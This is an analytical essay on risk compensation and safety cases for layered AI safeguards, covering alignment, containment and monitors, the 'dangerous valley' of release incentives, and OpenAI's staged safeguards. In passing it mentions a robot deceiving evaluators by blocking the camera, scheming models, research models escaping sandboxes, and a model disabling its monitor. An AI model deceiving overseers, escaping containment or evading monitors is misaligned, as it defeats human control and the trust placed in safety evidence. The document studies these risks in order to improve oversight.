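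Viscusi acknowledged that he could not separate the effect of the caps from other changes in behaviour during the 1970s. Studies of deaths also suggest, contrary to his findings, that child-resistant packaging saved lives. In *Child Resistant Packaging Saves Lives*, the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) estimates that the packaging saved about 700 children from fatal poisoning by aspirin and prescription medicine, after allowing for the general decline in accidental child deaths and for changes in how much medicine people used. A later CPSC study, described in Packaging World's *CR packaging matters*, estimated that it saved 460 children between 1974 and 1992, preventing 45 per cent of the deaths that would otherwise have occurred.

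These findings do not directly contradict Viscusi's, since he studied poisonings and the CPSC studied deaths. A cap might slow children down enough that they swallow fewer pills, even if just as many children swallow some. The CPSC was also assessing rules that it enforced, and its figures, like Peltzman's, depend on a projection of how many people would have died without the rules. If the CPSC's figures are roughly right, any extra carelessness cancelled only part of the protection against death. Gregory Rodgers, the CPSC economist who conducted the later study, still warned that child-resistant does not mean childproof and that safe storage matters most.

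*The Effect of Product Safety Regulation on Safety Precautions* (Viscusi and Cavallo, 1994) also used an experiment to examine the middle step of risk compensation, the fall in perceived risk. In it, 200 people tried cigarette lighters with a child-resistant feature. They thought the new lighters were safer, but there was no clear evidence that they overestimated the improvement. A parent who judges the lighter's safety accurately may still take fewer precautions with it, and the household can end up safer overall.

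### Support for a second remedy

Adding one remedy can also make people less willing to adopt another. Critics of "nudges", policies that steer people's choices without forbidding anything or costing them much, had long suspected that nudges reduce support for stronger measures. The economist Richard Thaler looked for evidence of this in 2017 and found only a reference to a newspaper opinion piece. *The Hidden Cost of Nudging*, by Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein, explains that this lack of evidence led them to run six experiments, published in 2019.

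Participants imagined they were policymakers considering a carbon tax of $40 per ton. Some could only accept or reject the tax. Others could also choose a nudge that would enrol households in a renewable energy plan unless they opted out. In later experiments, everyone decided on both policies, some starting with the tax and others with the nudge.

| Experiment | Support for the tax alone, or decided first | Support with the nudge available, or decided first |
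|---|---|---|
| 201 people online | 70% | 55% |
| Repeat of the first experiment | 72% | 63% |
| Same, with the costs of the tax stressed | 46% | 38% |
| Green energy nudge, costs stressed | 45% | 26% |
| Nudge about retirement savings instead | 44% | 44% |
| Larger online sample, varying the order | 61% | 43% |
| Graduates of a public policy school | 76% | 59% |
| Final experiment, varying the order | 70% | 60% |

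The overall pattern was consistent, although the falls in the second, third and last rows were not statistically significant on their own. A nudge about retirement savings reduced support for higher social security contributions from 59 to 41 per cent but did not affect support for the carbon tax, so people were not simply reluctant to approve two policies.

Hagmann and colleagues also found two ways to remove the effect. In the final experiment, 72 per cent of participants who considered the nudge first but learned that it would do little to reduce total emissions supported the tax. Support was 73 per cent among those who instead learned that the government could use the revenue to lower other taxes. Neither piece of information made the nudge significantly less popular.

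A better explanation of these results than dilution alone is that the green nudge gave people a reason to reject a tax they did not want to pay. Participants tended to rate the nudge as at least as effective as the tax, although it would achieve far less. Even those who knew that the tax would do more were less likely to choose it when the nudge was available. Dilution does not fully explain the results because, if each additional means lowered the perceived usefulness of the others, considering the tax first should have made the nudge less attractive too. Support for the nudge was about 86 per cent in the larger online sample whichever policy people considered first.

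For AI safeguards, this suggests that adding an easy layer is more likely to reduce support for a burdensome one than the reverse. Adding a simple automated monitor could make a developer less willing to accept containment that delays its engineers, but a developer that already has strict containment has little reason to refuse a simple monitor. Telling decision-makers how much the monitor achieves by itself might prevent this problem. However, all of these choices were hypothetical, so participants would not have to pay the tax they approved.

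A new remedy might also increase support for other remedies, if it reminds people how serious the problem is. For example, if a developer announces that it has built an emergency shutdown for its models, the news might alarm staff as much as it reassures them, and make them more willing to support other safeguards. A green energy nudge probably wouldn't cause the same alarm, because it sounds harmless.

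### When people compensate

Whether people compensate for a safeguard seems to depend on how visible it is, how much they gain from taking more risk, and whether they control the other precaution. The next table applies these conditions to the cases above. Its middle columns are rough judgements.

| Case | Visible to the person? | Gain from more risk or less precaution | Who controls the other precaution? | Compensation found |
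|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula One cars | yes | very large, since speed wins races | the driver | about full, on average |
| Seat-belt laws | yes | small, a slightly quicker trip | the driver | little or none in most estimates |
| Medicine caps | yes | small but daily, less trouble with bottles | the parent | disputed |
| Green nudge and carbon tax | yes | avoiding a costly tax | the participant | support fell by 8 to 19 points |

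A safeguard's visibility explains little by itself. Drivers feel a seat belt every time they put it on, yet most seem to drive as before. The gain from taking more risk fits the results better, since racing drivers had far more to win from extra speed than commuters did. Medicine caps complicate this, because parents gained little from being less careful. But putting a bottle away is a nuisance several times a day, and nothing bad usually happens when someone forgets. People may drop a tedious precaution for a much smaller reward than they would need to do something that feels dangerous.

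Everyone in the table controlled both the risk and the other precaution, so these cases can't show what happens when that control is divided between different people. In principle, dividing it should reduce compensation. A parent who trusts a cap can leave the bottle out, but a hospital nurse who trusts it must still follow the rules for locking the drug cupboard. The hospital could relax those rules, but it would have to do so deliberately, and someone could ask why.

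An AI developer meets all three conditions. It knows about every safeguard it installs, the same executives can decide how strict the safeguards are and what the model may do, and it can gain a great deal from taking more risk. After improving its monitor, a developer might skip a round of tests and release a model sooner because it expects the monitor to catch the problems the tests would have found. It might give the model access to systems it had previously kept off limits. Or it might train a more capable model than it would have been willing to train before. A developer is more like a racing team than a commuter in this respect, though it can measure its risks more carefully than a driver can during a race.

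### How safer models could lead to riskier releases

*Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) applies this reasoning to alignment. It describes a "dangerous valley" of intermediate safety, in which a model is safe enough that its developer wants to release it but not safe enough for the release to benefit society. Even a selfish developer will hold back a very unsafe model, because a catastrophe would hurt the company too, while everyone gains from the release of a very safe one. Making a very unsafe model somewhat safer can move it into the valley.

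A release can be worthwhile for the developer at a much higher risk of catastrophe than is worthwhile for society. In an invented example, a release would earn the developer $2 billion and benefit society, including the developer, by $3 billion in total. A catastrophe would cost the developer $20 billion and society $300 billion. The developer gains from the release if the chance of catastrophe is below 10 per cent, but society gains only if it is below 1 per cent.

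| Safeguards | Chance of catastrophe if released | Developer's expected gain from release | Society's expected gain from release | Does the developer release it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| alignment training only | 20% | −$2 billion | −$57 billion | no |
| monitoring added | 5% | +$1 billion | −$12 billion | yes |
| monitoring and containment added | 0.5% | +$1.9 billion | +$1.5 billion | yes |

Adding the monitor cuts the danger of a release to a quarter, but it raises the actual chance of catastrophe from zero to 5 per cent, because the developer would not have released the model without it. Adding containment as well brings that chance back down. A developer that adds safeguards one at a time could therefore pass through a period in which each new layer makes the model safer but raises the overall risk of catastrophe. Keeping the model unreleased until both layers are ready would avoid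 this, but the developer has a billion-dollar incentive not to wait.

Everyone in this example judges the risk correctly. Guest and colleagues treat mistaken confidence as a separate problem, which they call a false sense of security. It can arise when alignment work makes a model look safer than it is. Their example is a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead placed its hand between the object and the camera, so the people judging it thought it had succeeded. It can also arise when a method works well on current models but not on more capable ones, or when a company does safety work mainly to improve its reputation.

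Guest and colleagues give Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which was openly hostile after its release, as an example of a useful failure. Microsoft could apparently have trained away much of this behaviour with existing methods. They suggest that it may have been good for the world that Microsoft didn't, because the incident made people more aware of alignment problems without causing much harm, and the methods might not have worked on stronger models.

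Outside auditors can correct a false sense of security by showing how well a model's safeguards work. Accurate information does not solve the problem of the dangerous valley, because the developer already knows the risk and accepts it on everyone's behalf. For that, Guest and colleagues recommend licences that would let a regulator block a release, and a "windfall clause", under which a developer would share profits above a very high threshold. If the developer in the example had to give up three-quarters of its $2 billion, it would release the model only if the chance of catastrophe was below 2.5 per cent, so monitoring alone would no longer be enough for it to go ahead. Guest and colleagues also want developers to keep models on their own servers, so that they can restrict or withdraw any that prove more dangerous than expected.

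Guest and colleagues support more alignment work and expect measures like these to make it highly beneficial overall. They argue that developers' incentives could produce the dangerous valley, but report no measurements of it. The evidence of actual compensation comes from drivers, parents and survey participants. None of it shows how much more risk an AI developer accepts for each improvement in its safeguards, and the invented formulas above show only that the added risk could offset anywhere from very little of the improvement to more than all of it.

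A developer could measure compensation among its own teams by giving stronger containment to a few randomly chosen teams first and to the rest six months later, much as US states adopted seat-belt laws at different times. It would record which permissions each team requested, how many tests it ran before a launch and how often it overrode the monitor. If the teams with containment asked for wider access or ran fewer tests than those still waiting, the difference would be a direct estimate of compensation. The experiment would not capture company-wide decisions by senior managers, such as whether to train a more capable model. It could also understate the effect if the waiting teams relaxed too, as parents apparently did with bottles that had no safety cap.

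## How safety cases give credit to each layer

Before a company puts a dangerous system into use, it may have to persuade its board, an auditor or a regulator that the remaining risk is acceptable. Companies in nuclear power, aviation and some other industries do this with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, and some AI developers now include them in their safety policies. Anyone who writes a safety case for a system with several layers has to decide how much risk reduction to count for each layer. This amount, called the layer's protection credit, affects whether the company has any reason to strengthen or even maintain the layer.

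### Claims, arguments and evidence

Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, made an early proposal to use safety cases for the most capable AI systems. They divide a safety case into four parts. For the running example, with invented figures, these could be:

- Scope: for one year, staff use a particular version of the model to write and run software inside the company, with the present containment and monitor in place.
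- Objective: the chance that the model causes serious damage or leaks confidential data in that year is no higher than 1 in 10,000.
- Arguments: after alignment training, there is a 1 in 100 chance that the model makes a serious harmful attempt. Containment fails to stop such an attempt one time in ten, and the monitor misses one in ten of those that get past containment. Multiplying the three gives 1 in 10,000.
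- Evidence: test results for each layer, with an account of how the testers got them.

Reviewers presume that the system is unsafe until the developer convinces them otherwise, so the developer has to justify each credit. If the monitor stopped 90 of 100 test attempts, the developer can cite that result as evidence. To claim that the monitor will stop nine in ten real attempts, the developer also has to explain why real attempts would resemble those in the test. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, found this step missing from one framework for AI safety cases, which put evidence directly beneath the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack. Many safety engineers diagram the whole argument in goal structuring notation, which runs from the main goal at the top through supporting goals to the evidence.

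### When every claim must hold and when one layer is enough

In some safety cases, every claim has to be true. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) concerns a model trained by debate, one of the techniques that Dung and Mai compared. Its argument rests on four claims: the model has become good at debating, being good at debating makes it mostly honest, it will not become much less honest during use, and the setting can tolerate some errors. If each claim is 90 per cent likely to be true and they are independent, the chance that all four are true is only 66 per cent.

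A developer with several layers can instead argue that any one of them is enough to stop the harm. The table compares the two kinds of argument for three independent claims that each start at 90 per cent.

| | Confidence at first | If one claim rises to 99% | If one claim falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three must hold | 72.9% | 80.2% | 40.5% |
| Any one is enough | 99.9% | 99.99% | 99.5% |

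The claims in the first row are complements. All of them must hold, so a developer that neglects one loses the argument. Those in the second row are substitutes. Any one is enough, so a developer can let a layer decline from 90 to 50 per cent and lose less than half a percentage point of confidence. A developer could make either argument for the same containment and monitor, by claiming either that each stops nine in ten attempts or only that few attempts get past both.

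*Safety Cases* (Clymer and colleagues, 2024) combines the two. The developer first divides the system into subsystems and argues that each has an acceptably low chance of causing an unacceptable outcome by itself. It then argues that interactions between subsystems are also unlikely to cause one. A strong subsystem therefore cannot make up for a dangerous one. However, a subsystem can itself contain several layers. The paper's example is an AI agent together with a classifier that monitors its outputs. That pair could pass as a unit even if the classifier were poor.

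### Slack under a fixed target

In a sample safety case, Buhl and colleagues define unacceptable risk as a chance of 1 in 10 million or more each year of an event that kills at least 1,000 people. Reviewers can check a safety case against a specific threshold like this. But once the case shows that the layers together keep risk below the threshold, the developer earns no more credit for making any layer stronger.

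In the running example, the safety case just meets its target of 1 in 10,000. Suppose the developer improves containment so that it lets through 1 attempt in 50 instead of 1 in 10, which lowers the risk to 1 in 50,000. The monitor could then miss half the attempts that reach it, instead of a tenth, and the safety case would still pass, but the risk would be back to 1 in 10,000.

A fixed target can also force a developer to invest if its safety case falls short. *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases*, a forum post, gives an example involving scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims while appearing to cooperate. Favourable evidence might lower the estimated chance of scheming to 3 per cent. To reduce the risk of existential catastrophe to 0.25 per cent, the developer would still need further evidence that is 13 times as likely to appear if the system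 is safe as if it isn't (a likelihood ratio of 13 to 1). That evidence could show either that scheming is even less likely or that other safeguards keep the model under control.

The ratio depends heavily on how much credit the developer gives the first evidence. If that evidence had lowered the chance of scheming only to 10 per cent, the further argument would need a ratio of about 44 to 1. Generous credit for alignment training therefore cuts the ratio required for containment and monitoring by more than two-thirds. If that credit is undeserved, those layers will be too weak, even though the developer has followed the rules.

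### Reasonable practicability and minimum standards

British safety regulation requires those responsible for a risk to reduce it until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", and meeting a numerical target does not by itself satisfy this duty. Feakins and colleagues explain that the person responsible may stop when the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement.

Suppose an accident would cost $10 billion and the yearly risk is 1 in 50,000. A better monitor that halves the risk would prevent $100,000 of expected loss a year. If the monitor costs $150,000 a year, a developer with a fixed target of 1 in 10,000 does not have to buy it. Under the British duty, the developer probably would have to, because the cost is not grossly out of proportion to the benefit. But if containment then became a hundred times better, the same monitor would prevent only $1,000 of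 expected loss a year, and the developer could decline to buy it. The duty removes the cut-off at the target, but a strong layer still reduces what the developer must spend on the others.

Feakins and colleagues also think the duty helps with existential catastrophe, whose severity appears infinite in an ordinary risk calculation. This is doubtful, because if the loss were infinite, no precaution would be disproportionate. Someone would still have to put a finite value on the loss.

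A regulator that wants to keep every layer strong can set a minimum for each. For example, it could require the monitor to stop 90 per cent of test attempts with containment switched off. The developer would then have to keep the monitor at that standard even if containment improved. The IAEA's rule against using accident management to excuse design deficiencies has the same purpose.

The main objection to minimums is that they waste money. If containment lets through only one attempt in a thousand, a developer might spend $2 million improving a monitor that has almost nothing left to catch, when the same money could close a route that no layer guards. Rules can also discourage developers from thinking. Buhl and colleagues note that safety cases spread partly because, after accidents between the 1960s and 1980s, critics thought rule-based regulation did not encourage companies to assess the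 safety of their systems comprehensively. They add that very specific commitments may suit future AI systems badly because safeguards are changing so fast.

A minimum on results avoids part of this objection because the developer can still choose its methods. It also protects against credits that turn out to be wrong. The next table compares two hypothetical developers with the same calculated risk. In the last column, each layer has a 1 per cent chance of failing completely without anyone noticing, but the two never fail this way at once.

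| | Attempts that get past containment | Attempts the monitor then misses | Calculated risk per attempt | Risk allowing for unnoticed faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong containment, weak monitor | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2 | 0.05% | 0.55% |
| Two fairly strong layers | 1 in 100 | 1 in 20 | 0.05% | 0.11% |

A small chance of an unnoticed fault makes the lopsided arrangement five times as dangerous as the balanced one. The extra money for the monitor looks wasteful only if one is sure that containment works. A minimum also has a drawback, since developers get no credit for exceeding it and may treat it as a maximum.

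### Protection credits in chemical plants

Chemical engineers use a standard method called layer of protection analysis to assign credit to protective layers. They take one accident at a time, such as a reactor vessel bursting, and estimate the frequency of the event that could start it. They multiply that frequency by the failure probability of every layer that qualifies for credit and compare the result with a target.

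Suppose a vessel's cooling fails once every ten years, an operator fails to respond correctly to the alarm one time in ten, and a relief valve fails to open one time in a hundred. The vessel should then burst about once in 10,000 years. If the target is once in 100,000 years, the plant needs another layer that fails no more than one time in ten, such as an automatic shutdown. If the engineers had credited the relief valve with failing only one time in a thousand, the plant would not need the shutdown, so the credit given to one layer determines how strong the next must be and often how much is spent on it.

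A layer must therefore meet strict rules to get credit. It must be able to stop the accident on its own, and inspectors must be able to check that it works. It must also be independent of the event that starts the accident and of every other credited layer. If a broken temperature sensor caused the cooling failure, an alarm that uses the same sensor gets no credit. Two alarms that depend on one operator normally get a single credit between them.

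Engineers express the required strength of an automatic system as a safety integrity level. Feakins and colleagues suggest that the AI industry could develop something similar, though they acknowledge long-standing reservations about these levels. Each level covers a tenfold range of failure probability, so a shutdown at the lowest level may fail anywhere between one time in ten and one in a hundred. If analysts credit it with the weakest figure in that range, a plant gets no extra credit for improving the shutdown from one failure in 20 to one in 80, and loses none if it later deteriorates to one in 20.

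The independence rule would give no credit to a monitor that runs on the machine it watches if a model that broke out of containment could also switch the monitor off. The rule is harder to apply to partial overlap. In Yang's tests, a second AI judge caught about half the dangerous actions that the first had missed. Giving the second judge no credit would remove a reason to pay for it, even though it does some good. If the safety case gave it full credit, as if it caught nine in ten of those actions, the two judges together would miss about five times as many dangerous actions as the safety case implied.

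### Arguments with several legs

A company can support a single claim with separate lines of argument, which safety engineers call legs. Unlike a layer, which stops harm, a leg gives people a reason to believe a claim, so several legs can concern one layer. For example, a company could support the claim that the monitor stops nine in ten attempts with two legs, a test with simulated attacks and an inspection of the monitor's code.

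Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004), in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, tried to work out how much confidence a second leg, or line of argument, adds to a safety case. Engineers had used two legs for the software that protects the reactor at Sizewell B, a British nuclear plant, but they had no formal theory for calculating how much confidence this justified.

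Suppose engineers want to show that such software fails less than once in 1,000 demands. Software that failed exactly that often would have only about a 1 per cent chance of handling 4,603 test demands in a row without a failure. A clean run therefore gives the engineers 99 per cent confidence, as long as the tests resemble real operation. Let α be the doubt that remains if that assumption is true, and p the probability that it is false. If the engineers cautiously treat the claim as false whenever the assumption is, their total doubt is at most

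α × (1 − p) + p

With α and p both at 0.01, the total doubt is about 0.02, twice the doubt from the test alone. Running more tests reduces α, but the total cannot fall below p. A developer that keeps adding attacks of the same kind to its monitor tests will reach the same limit.

A second leg that depends on a different assumption can raise the limit. In Bloomfield and Littlewood's example, α and p are both 0.1, so one leg provides 81 per cent confidence. The benefit of the second leg depends on how likely both assumptions are to be false.

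| Chance that both assumptions are false | Confidence with two legs |
|---|---|
| 10% (they are always false together) | 81% |
| 5% | 85.5% |
| 1% | 89.1% |
| 0% | 90% |

The figures stop at 90 per cent because Bloomfield and Littlewood cautiously count two sound legs as no better than one. If they took the most generous view, that two sound legs make the claim certain, the figure would be 97.2 per cent with independent assumptions. They doubt that the assumptions are usually independent. For example, engineers who discover that their tests were unrealistic should also worry that they misunderstood the system when they wrote its specification, which the other leg may depend on.

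Each leg of a safety argument also costs money. Bloomfield and Littlewood report that safety assurance for about 20,000 lines of software on a Paris railway took 100 person-years, and that proving a system safe sometimes costs more than building it. A developer with a fixed budget may therefore have to choose between strengthening its monitor and proving how strong it already is. If reviewers grant credit only for what the developer can prove, the developer may get more credit by spending on proof, even though only strengthening the monitor stops more attacks.

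### How good news can lower confidence

Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, built a more detailed model of a safety argument with two legs. One leg is testing in which the software runs without failure, and the other is a mathematical proof that the software matches its written specification. In one example, each leg alone left a doubt of 0.12, and the two together reduced it to 0.045. In another, adding a favorable verification result to a favorable testing result lowered confidence.

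| Evidence | Confidence that the software fails less than once in 1,000 demands |
|---|---|
| None | 80.0% |
| Verification succeeds | 96.6% |
| Tests show no failures | 99.96% |
| Both | 96.7% |

This happens because software may succeed either because it is good or because the engineers judged it by a faulty standard. Littlewood and Wright cautiously assume that software always passes verification when the specification is wrong. With these figures, it has less than a 1 per cent chance of passing when the specification is right, since even very reliable software usually contains some small fault. A pass therefore raises the probability of a faulty specification from 0.03 per cent to 3.9 per cent. In the example, people who get the specification wrong also tend to get the method for recognising test failures wrong, so the clean test results become less convincing too.

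An AI auditor could reason in the same way. Suppose the auditor expects even a good monitor to miss a few harmful actions in a review, but the monitor misses none. The reviewers may have used the same incomplete list of harmful actions as the engineers who built the monitor. If the earlier tests also relied on that list, the auditor has a reason to trust them less.

Littlewood and Wright concede that some of their figures look unrealistic, and they take no position on whether real experts would run into the problem. They could not find an example in which clean test results reduced the confidence gained from verification, but in one case adding nearly 20,000 clean tests to a successful verification raised confidence only from 67.018 to 67.025 per cent. The more practical danger is probably that a developer pays for a second leg, assumes it has removed most of the doubt about containment,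 and relaxes monitoring because of a credit that the evidence does not support.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Leaking fuel had touched a hot pipe. The Ministry of Defence had a safety case for the aircraft. It took nearly four years to produce and cost more than £400,000, according to the official inquiry, quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

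Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry, published the Nimrod Review in 2009. In the executive summary, reprinted as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod XV230*, he called the production of the safety case "a story of incompetence, complacency, and cynicism". The people involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so writing the safety case became a box-ticking exercise.

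Haddon-Cave (2017) later reported in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that the ministry had left the safety case to the aircraft's manufacturers. Nobody who flew or maintained the Nimrods took part, and few of them knew that the safety case existed. Its writers had not properly dealt with 40 per cent of the risks, including the fatal one. The safety case was also the best opportunity to notice a missing layer. The compartment where the fire started had no fire suppression system, although fuel could reach 400-degree pipes there, and the writers failed to address this.

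Haddon-Cave found similar faults in military safety cases generally. Their writers gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones, and auditors checked whether people had followed the process, not whether the arguments were any good. He thought safety cases had become dangerous because they gave people a false sense of security.

The Nimrod accident is good evidence of complacency, but weaker evidence that safety cases cause companies to spend less on safeguards. The ministry was also cutting its funding, reorganising and flying an ageing aircraft more often, and fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s had alarmed no one long before the safety case existed. The ministry gave the aircraft credit for its clean record, which is weak evidence about the risk of a rare accident. It did not neglect one layer because it had added another.

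Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases and called them invaluable when used properly. He recommended shorter documents, written inside the organisation with help from the people who operate and maintain the equipment. He also wanted to rename them "risk cases", to remind people that their purpose is to manage risk. Drawing on two researchers at the University of York, he argued that a safety case should identify where controls are inadequate and help managers decide where to spend money. If AI developers followed that advice, the safety case would list a weak monitor as work to be funded, even if the overall claim passed.

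### Confirmation bias and the defenders' replies

Nancy Leveson, the safety researcher who criticised Reason's assumption of independent barriers, is probably the best-known critic of safety cases. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) notes that her objections resemble Haddon-Cave's. One concerns confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports a conclusion already reached. An engineer whose task is to show that a system is safe may never look hard for ways it could be unsafe. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, reports research suggesting that it is extremely difficult or even impossible to write a safety case without this bias. The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* warns of a related "paperwork culture", in which employees spend their time arguing that a system is safe and little time making it safe.

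With several layers, this bias in one team's testing can reduce how much another team invests in its layer. If the containment team picks tests that containment is likely to pass, containment will get too much credit. The monitoring team can then meet its share of a fixed overall target with a weaker monitor, even if its own testing was honest.

Habli, Alexander and Hawkins defend safety cases but accept part of the criticism. They reject objections that they think rest on false premises, such as the idea that engineers write safety cases only at the end of development, but they regard confirmation bias as a credible risk. They add that people could ask the same questions of any safety activity. In *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, a practitioner replied to Leveson that experienced assessors work in much the same way with or without safety cases, and that some companies present the same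 arguments under both systems. He saw no sign of a systematic bias, though that is one person's impression. Buhl and colleagues report that practitioners mostly consider safety cases effective, but that there is little empirical evidence for this view.

One remedy is to make the search for weaknesses part of building the safety case. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) propose ranking "defeaters", which are doubts that could undermine an argument. A developer considers how likely each doubt is to be correct, how much it would reduce confidence in the main claim or damage the argument's logic, and how much effort it would take to resolve. The ranking helps the developer decide what to spend money on first. However, when any one of several layers is supposed to be enough, a doubt about a single layer barely changes confidence in the main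 claim, so it will tend to rank low. A doubt about whether the layers fail together will rank much higher, but only if someone includes it in the list.

Barrett and colleagues also recommend showing executives the level of confidence visually where possible. However, Haddon-Cave warned that large, colourful diagrams can make both their creators and their viewers overconfident.

### The debate over safety cases for AI

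AI researchers disagree about whether writing safety cases improves their thinking. In *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases*, Joshua Clymer says that writing them helped him understand how to reduce AI risks and made him consider problems too rare to appear in tests but common enough to occur in use. The article also warns that asking people to argue that a system is safe may encourage them to reason towards the answer they want.

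Buhl and colleagues' best argument is that a safety case exposes assumptions a company might otherwise leave unstated. Many developers promise to add safeguards once a model reaches a certain capability level. In a safety case, they would have to explain why a model below that level is safe enough, and outsiders could challenge the explanation. So a developer could not claim credit for a layer such as containment without explaining what it is supposed to stop. But Buhl and colleagues leave developers free to choose their methods, so an outsider who accepts the overall case may have no grounds to object if one layer is weak. They also acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to reliably assure the safety of much more dangerous systems.

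Feakins and colleagues argue that much of the AI work uses the term "safety case" without the foundations behind it. AI researchers tend to ask whether a finished model is safe to deploy, whereas aerospace engineers judge an aircraft's safety by design decisions made throughout its development, and testing is only one step among many. Feakins and colleagues want AI safety cases to begin before training and continue until the developer retires the system. Their example is knowledge that could help someone make weapons of mass destruction. A developer cannot remove all of it from the training data, so it uses human feedback to discourage harmful answers, then adds another training method to reduce the remaining risk. Someone must then decide whether to accept the risk that is left or spend more to reduce it.

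A safety case that covers a system's whole life would probably help the earliest layers, because it includes careful choices about training data. If the argument starts only at deployment, a developer gets credit for containment and monitoring that reviewers can see, but little for those earlier choices. A whole-life case also commits the developer to checking later whether each layer still deserves its credit. However, Feakins and colleagues do not test whether developers would spend differently, and their own example shows how each layer can be sized to deal only with the risk the previous one left. They also report that the Ministry of Defence and others reviewed and rejected Haddon-Cave's idea of risk cases, so experts in established industries also disagree about how to remedy paper safety.

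Westover (2026) raises a more fundamental objection in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, written for the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. He argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable of great harm is safe. If a company had to halt development whenever auditors found its safety case unconvincing, the auditors would, in his view, have to rely on unprincipled judgements while under heavy pressure to let progress continue. He expects companies would carry on dangerously "but now with a stamp of approval".

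Buhl and colleagues accept much the same premise about future systems, but conclude that developers should start writing safety cases now and learn from them. The disagreement is about what happens while the methods are still immature. Westover's essay is a forecast, and he gives no example of a safety case that led auditors to approve a dangerous model. But his argument implies that if auditors cannot tell a strong layer from a weak one, a developer may get more credit per dollar spent on persuasion than per dollar spent on the layer.

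He also points out that some safeguards earn no credit. A safety case about deployment would not cover the theft of a model, or of the methods for building it, before deployment, so a company that invests only in what auditors examine would neglect security against theft. A company would also avoid trouble by not running its models on tasks where they might misbehave, such as tests of hacking ability, and so might learn less about whether its layers work.

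Westover supports risk assessment but would not rely on it alone. One of his proposals would bar companies from using a model for AI research until six months after they make it. A developer could not shorten this fixed delay by exaggerating the strength of containment, so it would have less reason to inflate the credit. Strengthening containment would not shorten the delay either, so developers would still need some other reason to invest in each layer.

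## What AI developers say and do about their layers

OpenAI began requiring safety cases for some of its own research in 2026. That year it also explained which safeguards it relies on at each stage of a model's life, and it twice paused training after models got past the barriers around them. Its statements and repairs show how one large developer treats its layers. Most of the evidence comes from the company itself, which was under pressure to show that it was being careful. Pausing a training run costs money, so it is better evidence of the company's priorities than a promise to invest.

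### Four layers from training to release

The company set out its approach on 18 November 2026 in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. A Japanese news report on the document, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), lists four layers:

- alignment, which makes the model itself behave as its developers intend;
- security and sandboxing, which limit the files, tools and networks the model can reach;
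- blocking safeguards, which judge users' requests and the model's actions and stop the dangerous ones;
- monitoring and response, which look for abnormal behaviour, investigate it and intervene if necessary.

Sandboxing is a form of containment, so three of the four match the running example. The blocking safeguards include classifiers, which automatically sort requests or actions into acceptable and dangerous. OpenAI relies on different layers at different stages.

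| Stage | How people use the model | Main layers |
|---|---|---|
| Research | training, tests and experiments in isolation | containment and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | staff do real work with it, outside isolation | alignment, classifiers and monitoring |
| External deployment | individuals and organisations use it widely | alignment, classifiers and later investigation of misuse |

To move to the next stage, a model has to pass a safety review that covers both the model and its safeguards.

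During training, OpenAI cannot yet be confident that a model is aligned. According to 日本時事新聞, it says that given the current state of research, it cannot rely on alignment alone to prevent harm. Research models have not finished their safety training, and they sometimes work in very large groups, such as the 10,000 agents that worked on a single mathematical problem in one experiment. They also take huge numbers of actions that no person reviews individually. OpenAI therefore surrounds them with three barriers: a sandbox with few permissions, a virtual machine that isolates the work from the host computer, and a boundary that cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. It keeps testing these barriers by having teams of its strongest models try to break out.

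Internal deployment removes much of this isolation. Staff can let the model access the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal systems, which OpenAI calls a major change in risk. The model must first pass tests of alignment and monitorability (how easily an observer can tell what it is doing and why). A model that writes its intention to cheat in its chain of thought, the reasoning it produces while working, is easier to monitor than one that leaves it out.

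OpenAI also says the July attack on Hugging Face showed that sandboxing alone cannot contain highly capable models. It now monitors every internal use of a frontier model with tools, and most other uses.

### Is the shift a form of substitution?

A model in a sealed sandbox can do little useful work for the company. This lost product performance is part of the company's investment in containment, so letting the model out reduces that investment. OpenAI allows this only after good test results for alignment and monitorability, which means it uses evidence about some layers to justify relaxing another.

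A more innocent explanation is that containment interferes with the work much more at this stage, since a model can't help staff with their code if it can't see the code. A developer might therefore loosen containment even if alignment were no better than before. Safety would then depend more on alignment because few other safeguards were left, not because the developer had decided that a better-aligned model needs less containment.

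To tell these explanations apart, researchers could compare models that do the same job. Alignment is substituting for containment if a model with better alignment scores gets wider permissions for the same work, but not if permissions depend only on what the job requires. Comparing a research model with a released product would not answer the question, because both the model and the job differ.

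The shift is safe only if the other layers improve enough to make up for the lost containment. Suppose, with invented figures, that an isolated model attempts something harmful in 1 task out of 100, containment lets through 1 attempt in 100, and the monitor misses 1 in 10 of those. Harm then occurs in 1 task out of 100,000. Outside isolation, the model needs so much access that containment lets through half the attempts, and the risk rises to 1 in 2,000. The developer could return the risk to its original level by improving alignment until the model attempts harm in 1 task out of 5,000, or by improving the monitor until it misses 1 attempt in 500.

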